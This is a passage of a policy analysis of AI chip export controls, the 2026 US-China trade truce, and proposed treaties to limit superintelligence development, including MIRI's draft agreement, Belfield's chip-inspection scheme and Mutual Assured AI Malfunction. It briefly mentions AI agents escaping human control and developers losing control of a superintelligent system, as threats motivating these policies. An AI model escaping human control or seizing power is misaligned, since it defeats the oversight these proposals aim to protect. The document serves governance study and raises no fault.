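The truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026, but Trump and Xi agreed in September to extend it to January 10, 2027, and both governments did. China continued to suspend a 24% tariff on American goods and its measures against 27 American companies, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The pause on the October rare-earth rules also continued. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until January 10 as well.

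Neither side was satisfied with the other's conduct. The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in October that rare earths were arriving, but not in the volume or at the pace China had agreed to. He thought parts of the Chinese government were cooperative and others "quite bureaucratic". In The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), a former senior US official says that some people in the US government believe China has promised too much and delivered too little. A licensing system lets Beijing reduce supply by processing applications slowly, without openly breaking the truce.

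Washington kept tightening its chip controls during the truce, announcing the rule on rented chips on November 16, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on November 24, China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had prolonged a pause without giving up its controls. Exports to the American military are still banned, and other exports still need licenses.

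Relations then worsened. On November 25, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and said it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. On November 30, China restricted exports of some advanced robots and their components to all countries, according to *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (The Business Times, 2026). Hours later, three US agencies warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China.

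So far, the threat to cut off rare earths has not deterred Washington from a rule that could set Chinese developers back by months. Beijing may be saving its strongest response for January, or it may have decided that a cutoff would hurt its own exporters too much. The truce lasts two months at a time, so both governments can reconsider often.

### The cost to allies

Washington needs other governments to enforce its controls on chipmaking machines, and their companies bear much of the cost. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, argues that the United States forced Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute and that both still resist parts of the rules. It lists ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix among the companies harmed and puts the industry's total losses at hundreds of billions of dollars.

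That total is hard to check because the controls raised some suppliers' sales at first. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before Japan and the Netherlands matched the American rules, and China's share of Besi's revenue has risen. The larger loss may come later, if Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei's SiCarrier replace the foreign machines and then compete with ASML and its Japanese rivals outside China. A government that expects this has a reason to delay each new restriction, as the Dutch and Japanese governments often have.

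China's retaliation also hurts countries that did not write the American rules. In Europe, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much as in China in 2026, and germanium nearly three times as much. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* predicted that the 0.1% rule would affect the main products of South Korea's chipmakers. In a related dispute over shipping, China sanctioned five US-linked units of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, though it has suspended those sanctions too. The truce gave Japan little protection, since China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, two months after the truce began.

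These costs could weaken a denial even if the United States were willing to bear its share. Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and South Korea, and both sell a great deal to China. A coalition of middle powers acting without Washington would face the same pressure and have less to offer its members.

### Small states with a bottleneck

Malaysia had no comparable way to resist, and within six days it agreed to follow the American rule on rented chips. Most possible havens are in the same position, because they buy chips and sell little that the chip suppliers cannot get elsewhere. A few small or poor states, however, control something scarce.

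The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the clearest recent case among mineral exporters, imposed an export quota on cobalt, a battery metal. The price rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because of the country's restrictions, and the IEA now projects a cobalt shortage over the next decade. Indonesia has a similar position in nickel refining. But China is the largest refiner of cobalt, so a Congolese embargo would hurt Chinese refineries before it hurt the United States or the Netherlands. A poor state that stops exporting its main product also loses income it badly needs, whereas rare earths bring China only a tiny part of its export earnings.

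The Netherlands and Taiwan have far more leverage. If the Netherlands stayed outside an agreement, it could threaten to withhold EUV machines from countries that refused to sell it chips. ASML, which makes the machines, needs American and German parts, so both sides would suffer, but the parties to the agreement could hardly treat the Netherlands as they might treat a haven with no chip industry. Whether denial can restrain a state therefore depends on whether that state controls something its suppliers need, as larger states usually, but not always, do.

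Malaysia could gain some leverage as buyers turn away from China, because it has much of the rare-earth refining capacity outside China.

### How long China's lever will last

The 2025 truce supports the view that nobody can deny chips to a major power for long. Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration also wanted to avoid an economic confrontation before the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters notice closed car factories much sooner than a Chinese training run, and a decade-long agreement to deny chips would have to survive several election campaigns.

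The opposing view is that China's leverage will weaken as others build mines, refineries and magnet plants. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than 1% of the value of the production at risk in a single year. Japan's experience gives some reason for optimism. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked together to reduce total demand, which is now 30% lower. Rare-earth refining also became slightly less concentrated in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, while refining of most other minerals became more concentrated. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) treats rare earths as evidence that government action can work.

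Efforts to build supply outside China have progressed most in mining, where China's hold was weakest. By 2035, planned magnet production outside China would use only about a third of what mines outside China could supply. A new refinery outside the dominant producing country costs 20% to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. For one important step in magnet making, only one company outside China sells the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. China's October rules also covered processing equipment and technology, so Beijing was withholding the machines as well as the product from magnet makers, as Washington does with Chinese chipmakers.

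Stockpiles could protect the supplier states while they build alternative sources of supply. The IEA estimates that holding a year's imports of magnet materials for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. The truce came less than seven months after the April 2025 controls, so a stockpile of that size could have covered the magnet shortage throughout. It would not have covered gallium, yttrium or the other materials that chipmakers need. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost under $900 million a year. Stockpiling is by far the cheapest way for supplier states to prepare before denying chips to China, and China prepared in the same way when it hoarded high-bandwidth memory.

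Each side is thus trying to escape its dependence before the other does. China's own EUV machines are probably still years away. The supplier states have the easier technical problem, because engineers outside China already know how to refine rare earths and make magnets. These states mainly need money, equipment and customers willing to pay more, but it is less certain that they will get the money. Advanced economies committed around $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, over four times as much as in 2023, but governments have paid out far less than they promised, and total investment in the sector fell by 9%.

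China can also restrict exports other than rare earths. The number of mineral categories under Chinese export controls has tripled since 2023, and the IEA estimates that a complete halt in trade in battery-grade graphite would put over $300 billion a year of production outside China at risk. In November 2026, China extended its controls to robots. Stockpiles offer much less protection against controls on manufactured goods than against controls on minerals.

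## A proposed agreement led by the United States and China

A coalition that included both the United States and China would avoid most of these drawbacks, because it would never have to deny chips to either of them. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes such a coalition. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would likely destroy humanity, but argues that even a 10% chance would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. An agreement with milder aims would need similar rules on chips.

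### What the draft would require

The draft limits the size of training runs and the number of chips anyone may keep without monitoring. The last column shows how many H100s would reach each limit in 90 days if they ran at 35% of peak speed, as assumed for the haven.

| Activity | Rule for parties | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 370 |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned | 37 |
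| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | 4 to 370 |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility | |

An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so a developer cannot lower its total by using less precise numbers. But an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so an 8-bit run would reach the main limit with about 185 chips.

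The two kinds of limit support each other. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. At 35% of full speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly six years. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the training ban only very slowly. To stop owners from combining small clusters, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same job, or have a link faster than 25 gigabits per second, which ordinary internet connections cannot match. Parties would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities.

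An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus, at first with only the United States and China as members. A technical body would employ the inspectors and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China does not recognize it as a state. The draft proposes to follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement that includes the United States.

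Only parties could own or operate chips and chip factories that might contribute to superintelligence. Chip sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to close. The draft would also restrict research into cheaper training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The parties could arrest researchers for doing this work abroad, so moving would not exempt them.

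The draft calls its penalties protective actions. They start with sanctions and visa bans and can escalate to cyber operations, then to the seizure or destruction of hardware. A state that used force would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. The council would review whether the action had been necessary.

### MIRI's case for partial membership

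Critics of a halt usually object that cautious countries would stop and reckless ones would overtake them. MIRI accepts that countries outside the agreement could cause problems well before they built anything dangerous. They could recruit researchers, sell AI services more cheaply than companies bound by the rules, and let member countries hide research on their territory. Monitoring them also costs money, which discourages small countries from joining early.

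MIRI's proposal would deny chips to non-parties and give states other reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's data centers for permitted purposes, and rich members would pay much of the cost of monitoring. Companies in non-party states would lose the coalition as a market for their AI services.

MIRI wants nearly every country to join, with at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191. It considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of chips join. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Denying chips is meant to extend that second period, and MIRI does not claim that it could replace Chinese membership.

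The phrase "very large numbers of chips" covers more countries than it seems to. One percent of the world's stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that Chinese companies will rent about 750,000 H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026, most of them in Malaysia. If Malaysia's government seized those data centers, it would have a great deal of computing power without owning a chip factory. It is unlikely to try, since it gave in within days to pressure from Washington alone. But an embargo on new chips would not remove the chips already in Johor, so the coalition would have to recruit countries like Malaysia before it started denying chips to outsiders.

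None of these measures would work on a major power. If China stayed out of the agreement, Huawei, at its 2026 rate, could make chips with the computing power of 370 H100s in under four hours. The draft's ban on chip research would hold the parties' chips at their current level while Chinese engineers kept improving theirs. Disabling Chinese data centers would mean attacking a state with nuclear weapons. Even according to the draft, the strongest states will join only if it suits their interests.

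Even if the United States and China both joined the agreement, each might protect its partners, as both did with Pakistan in the 1980s. Under the draft, the council could adopt new measures only if both governments agreed.

### Can denial stop a few hundred chips?

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is so low that it would be hard to enforce by refusing to sell chips. The Nvidia server rack found in Shanghai held 72 chips. Racks of that size normally contain Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so two such racks could exceed the limit in 90 days.

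The limit on further training is lower still. A non-party could download an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and exceed 10²³ FLOP of additional training with 37 H100s, which would fit in five ordinary eight-chip servers. Because nobody can recall published models, the draft relies on preventing large modifications to them. Inspectors might manage that inside party states, but in a non-party state the coalition would have to keep out a shipment that fits in one truck.

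MIRI can reasonably respond that it set the limit far below the level at which it expected models to become dangerous. A haven that trained slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods would get a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. Denying chips would then only have to prevent a much larger run, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP run that needs 37,000 chips.

That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match Kimi K2.5 with 10²⁴ FLOP by about August 2027, or by about January 2027 if it falls sixfold a year. The technical body could respond by lowering the limit for parties, but a non-party would ignore the new limit, and suppliers would have to stop even smaller shipments. The plan therefore depends on the research ban at least as much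 as on the chip embargo.

The coalition would have to rely on intelligence and force against a haven with a few hundred chips. A data center of that size uses about half a megawatt, too little to stand out on satellite images or in a country's electricity statistics. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments treat states that defy a nonproliferation agreement. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, and sabotage delayed Iran's enrichment program without ending it. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence built by a non-party would be as bad as a large nuclear war. Four states outside the nuclear treaty have built bombs, so the agreement would have to work much better than that treaty has.

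### Withdrawal by one of the leaders

A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help neutralize its large clusters and anything else that could contribute to superintelligence. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

Strong states have seldom accepted terms that require them to give something up before leaving a treaty. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for requiring states to give up weapons they already have. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave that treaty, and its navy used the time to design the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. None of these treaties required the departing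 state to give anything up first.

MIRI's wind-down clause would be an improvement if a departing state obeyed it. But a government that left to build more powerful AI would have little reason to surrender its chips first. The United States or China could also use its seat on the council, where any member can block a decision, to prevent the steps needed to disarm it.

The year's notice gives little protection without the wind-down. China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents could on paper perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Spreading one training run across many types of chips in many buildings would lose much of that speed, but even a tenth of the chips could do it in under three weeks. The United States' main defense would be to resume its own training, which would end the agreement.

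MIRI acknowledges this weakness in the draft and says that if the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose to keep the chips running so that people could go on using existing AI, and it argues that chips concentrated in known places are easier to disable in an emergency. The threat to disable them is serious for a data center in a haven, but much less believable for one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, where carrying it out would be an act of war between nuclear powers.

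If China left the agreement, denial could still restrict what it did later. It would lose access to foreign memory and chipmaking machines, and its existing chips would gradually fall behind. But that pressure would take years to matter, while a state that left with its chips intact could train a dangerous model within weeks.

### Chip controls as bargaining leverage

Because the plan needs China to take part, the controls might be most useful as something to trade away. There is good evidence that Beijing wants relief from them. During the 2025 trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On December 1, 2026, its commerce ministry complained that the rules on rented chips and advanced manufacturing were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Washington also showed in the 2025 truce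 that it will suspend a control in exchange for something it wants.

However, the two governments value different things. Washington has offered finished H200 chips, and Beijing has kept most of them out. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders". Foreign memory would be worth much more to China, because a shortage of it limits Huawei's output. MIRI's draft makes the same kind of offer as Washington. It would presume approval for sales of finished chips to China but not of chipmaking machines, and it would forbid the research China needs to catch up.

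China would also have to accept a permanent disadvantage in computing power, unless the parties negotiated a different division. In 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was 60% of the American or British limit, and resentment of that ratio was one reason it later left the treaty. China could reasonably ask for more chips as a condition of joining, but those chips would make a later Chinese withdrawal more dangerous.

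In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House doubts that the controls are worth much. It argues that smugglers evade them, that better methods increasingly substitute for computing power, and that countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from having the best model. It cites DeepSeek, which built a strong model cheaply despite the controls.

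The first two reasons are partly right, but smugglers have not brought in enough high-bandwidth memory to supply Huawei's factories, and Chinese developers still lack chips, as Chatham House acknowledges. The third reason arguably makes the controls more valuable in a negotiation, because serving AI to hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of chips. Chatham House also focuses on slowing China down and does not consider whether Beijing would accept limits on training in return for relief from the controls.

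Its argument is stronger on timing and trust. If controls lose force as Chinese industry improves, Washington should trade them away soon. Based on Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's memory supply, the controls may give Washington the most leverage in 2027, after Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out and before Chinese production catches up. But Washington has changed its chip rules for China four times since April 2025, so Beijing has little reason to make lasting concessions in exchange for relief that this president or the next might withdraw.

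Chatham House would prefer allied governments to combine export controls with limits on training runs and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. But it notes that American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, so these rules would last only as long as Washington or Beijing supported them. This approach would therefore also need the support of both governments.

### Would China cheat?

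Many American opponents of a deal expect China to sign it and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons program for about two decades. That treaty had no inspections, but MIRI's draft provides for many. The United States and China would each keep using their own intelligence services, and inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site with 24 hours' notice. Officials would interview AI researchers, and the parties would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so a large secret project would probably have to recruit people whose absence others would notice.

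Counting the chips would be harder. Even if inspectors found 99.9% of the computing power in China, they would miss about 1,800 H100-equivalents, nearly five times what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. If China hid 1%, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5. Suppliers' sales records would help inspectors check the chips that China bought legally, but would omit smuggled ones.

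The Chinese government would have at least as much to worry about. The five largest American owners of AI chips have about 14 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of those would be enough for a training run three-quarters the size of Grok 4's. MIRI expects each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and given these numbers, both would be right to check. Inspections could plausibly detect the diversion of tens of thousands of chips in either country, because that many need a large building and a lot of electricity, but they could not rule out the diversion of a few hundred. An agreement could therefore enforce a limit near 10²⁶ FLOP on the United States and China much more credibly than a limit of 10²⁴.

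### US-China talks on AI

MIRI suggests that governments work toward its draft agreement in stages. Washington and Beijing would first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

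The two governments have begun with part of the second step. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The United States had proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

China's commerce ministry said the dialogue held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who run the trade talks, also lead the dialogue. The American side called the November meeting the inaugural one, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China and the United States probably disagree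 about what to call the September conversation, which was one item in the trade talks. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next session for November 27. It is unclear whether that session took place.

Bessent has said that the talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on November 10, he added methods for testing advanced models before release to the list, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on November 24, suggested that the talks go further and cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Nobody has publicly proposed limits on training runs or counts of chips for the agenda.

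The most concrete result so far concerns military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent denied that it affected the competition between the two countries and said American companies needed to keep their lead.

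Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. His department leads the dialogue for the American side, helped write the November rule on rented chips, and has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Because the same officials handle trade, chips and AI safety, they could in principle exchange a concession in one area for one in another. A quarrel over tariffs could also stop the talks on AI.

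Both presidents have said they want some AI rules. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, and the Chinese embassy called for keeping AI under human control, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But that same week, Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role. A council in which two governments limit everyone's AI training, including their own, fits neither position.

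On December 4, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain" with its export controls (Gulf News, *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, a danger the dialogue is supposed to address as well. Trump and Xi plan to meet again on December 14 and 15 at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia, less than four weeks before their trade truce expires.

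## Proposed agreements that leave a superpower outside

MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to join, but other proposals are meant to work even if at least one of them stays out. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would sell advanced chips only to states that accept inspection. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes restraining great powers by threatening their data centers. A 2025 proposal calls for middle powers (influential states with no frontier AI developer of their own) to form a coalition and cut off both superpowers until they join.

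### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield's proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states under international inspection. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for large training runs and check that members applied them. Members could sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency found compliant. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the safeguards. The rules would cover less than 1% of chips made on processes below 7 nanometers and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, leaving out those in phones and laptops.

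Belfield would build this up from existing export controls. Suppliers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and report each transfer to a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Next, the last recorded holder would become responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would have enforcement features such as location checks, in which an inspector's server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. A chip could also require a digital certificate that is renewed regularly, and slow down or stop without it.

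That last feature would give suppliers some control over chips after the sale. But it would not affect chips already in use, and new hardware takes years to design.

A state would join mainly because its chips go out of date and it has to keep buying new ones. Belfield also expects governments that regulate their own developers to resent a haven that undercuts them. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively, and they already cooperate on export controls. Belfield expects complaints from big buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but neither can make the chips.

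China could refuse to join and be little worse off, because it would face roughly the controls it faces now. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fears of espionage. Unlike today's controls, the agreement could offer Beijing relief in exchange for inspections. But Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved without requiring inspections, so it might well prefer Huawei's chips to foreign ones that come with inspectors.

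In his September 2024 paper, Belfield described smuggling as small and Chinese self-sufficiency as years if not decades away. Chinese companies have since obtained several hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents, and Huawei is making 880,000 a year. Whether this undermines the agreement depends on which training runs are dangerous. Belfield expected training runs to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and wanted the regulated size to rise with the frontier. On the assumptions used for the haven, a run of that size would need about 37 million H100s for 90 days. The four million or so that Chinese companies can use would take more than two years, even if they did nothing else. Denying chips could therefore keep China out of the largest runs for some time, but it could not keep China below a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield concedes that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if training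 methods improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over distant sites.

### Sabotage between great powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would deny chips to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. For superpowers they describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the United States rushed to build superintelligence, it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, including China, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate China. Either way, China would have a reason to disable the project first, and the United States, knowing this, would have a reason not to start.

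They divide the tools this way because the two kinds of opponent have different weaknesses. A great power already has many chips, so refusing to sell it more would come late. It also has huge data centers that a rival can find and attack, and a government that can weigh the consequences. A terrorist group has little that a rival could threaten and may not care about threats, but it has to get its chips from somebody. Keeping chips from such groups also protects the standoff, which works only if everyone with a dangerous project responds to deterrence.

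The threats would escalate in steps. Spies would first read the messages of a rival's developers. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly damage a training run, for instance by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the early steps would usually be enough. A state could try to protect its data center by burying it, but construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could strike before it was finished.

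Deterrence is attractive for an agreement that leaves out a strong country because it doesn't require that country's signature. However, members must be able to see what the non-member is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI paper, suggests that deterrence may depend on tracking chips early and on early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want understandings against fortified data centers, and inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves customers. A non-member that refused all of these measures would be the hardest to deter.

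Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. If American engineers blame a failed training run on a software bug, Washington learns nothing about Chinese resolve and tries again. If they discover the sabotage, Washington may retaliate. The proposal calls for each side's willingness to attack to be common knowledge, which favors open threats over deniable attacks, even though deniable attacks carry the least risk of war.

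Simulation games give some reason to worry about the timing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. States that were behind frequently started a conflict near the end to stop a rival from locking in its dominance, which ruined some games in which safety work had gone very well. These are the organizers' impressions, and players risk nothing by starting a war. Still, the game reproduces the theory's central incentive, that a state has most reason to attack when it has almost lost. Defenders of deterrence would answer that the attack should come much earlier, as covert sabotage. That requires a rival to conclude that a project has become dangerous while the evidence is still ambiguous.

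The country leading in AI could lower the risk of attack by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear that one country, most plausibly the United States, could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every field and stay in that position indefinitely. The paper considers ways for Washington to show that it would not abuse such power, including diplomacy, AI models instructed to respect other countries' sovereignty, hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and rules on who in government can use the systems. Those rules could ease a rival's fear without removing it, because the rival would have to trust the next president to keep them.

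Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary halt because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and because neither side could verify the other's compliance. Yet the MIRI draft provides for inspections and, as a last resort, attacks on facilities, so the disagreement is mostly about whether great powers would sign. Deterrence on its own would do less than a halt. It discourages either side from rushing for dominance, but two superpowers advancing at the same pace could both reach a dangerous level of capability without feeling much threatened by each other. It also works badly on small projects, because China could fit the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a data center that looks like many others.

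### A coalition without either superpower

The 2025 middle-power proposal addresses countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor persuade the racers to stop. At present their best option may be to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins, a gamble the proposal calls the "vassal's wager". Even a winner with good intentions could lose control of its AI. The proposal therefore calls on middle powers to jointly press all countries, including the United States and China, to accept a system of inspections such as the one in Articles IV to IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

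The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, signatories could show that they were willing to act without giving anything up or provoking a superpower alone. Afterwards they would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would list forbidden kinds of AI research and a penalty for each, ranging from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would act at once, so a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation.

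With each new member, a superpower would lose more by staying out. The proposers also hope to set the superpowers against each other, because the first to join would regain access to the coalition's goods while its rival remained cut off. This incentive is limited because a superpower that joined would have to stop the research it most wanted the chips for.

The two thresholds are a poor measure of power over chips. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of world GDP but have just under 10% of the population, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil, to reach 20%. India, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Canada, Brazil and Australia would together pass both thresholds without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, the four places that matter most for making chips. That group could impose tariffs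 on American AI services, but its main influence over the chip supply would be the German optics and lasers in ASML's machines. An agreement that relied on denying chips would do better to wait until all four places had joined, however small their share of the world's population.

### The United States as the holdout

Suppose those four did join, and the United States refused. American companies design most AI chips but depend on all four to make them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and other materials, production tools and high-bandwidth memory among the things Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to American industry. The waits below are rough guesses based on how long chip companies usually take to build factories and approve new suppliers.

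| Supplier | What American AI chips need from it | What the United States could use instead | Wait for large quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced processors and packaging | Intel's factories, TSMC's in Arizona and Samsung's in Texas | Two to five years |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron, once it makes advanced memory at home | Two to four years |
| Netherlands | EUV machines, spare parts and repairs | Machines already in American factories | More than five years for new machines |
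| Japan | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and tools | American and other foreign suppliers for some of these | One to three years |

The United States would start from a much better position than China. Intel already makes processors with EUV machines in Arizona and owns packaging plants. TSMC's Arizona factory began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in 2025, though the wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Washington could take over foreign-owned plants like TSMC's in an emergency, but it would still need Taiwanese engineers, Japanese chemicals and Dutch spare parts to run them.

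Memory would probably run short first. Micron is American, but it has made its most advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, and its new factory in Idaho is due to start production only in 2027. Until then, an embargo by Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would stop nearly all production of high-bandwidth memory for American chips. A treaty that must cover a fifth of the world's population takes a long time to negotiate, so American companies would have warning and could stockpile memory, as Chinese companies did in December 2024.

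Meanwhile, the United States could use the chips it already has. The five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Nvidia makes 23 million in 2026 and 78% of them go to the United States, the same share as in the first half of the year, the American total will be at least 30 million by the end of the year.

Those chips would last for years at the failure rate of the university cluster described earlier, with about 24 million still working after six. They would support the present rate of growth for a much shorter time. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they are now at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1.8 million H100s for 90 days. With no new chips, developers could keep up that growth for

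years = log(chips available for one run ÷ 1.8 million) ÷ log(5)

If a single training run could use all 30 million chips, growth would continue for about 21 months. Customers, experiments and rival companies would also need chips, though, and if one run could get only a quarter of them, growth would continue for about 11 months. An embargo like this would therefore sharply slow a superpower's AI progress within a year or two, but would not stop it, because developers could still train for longer and benefit from better methods.

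The embargo would also disrupt American plans far more than Chinese ones. China already does without most of these goods, while the United States would lose a supply that has more than doubled its stock in a year. Officials in Washington would see the coalition as helping China catch up, even if China faced the same rules. The United States would still have a large lead, with 30 million H100-equivalents against about four million that Chinese companies can use, so China would need many years of growing production to overtake it.

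### What Washington could do in return

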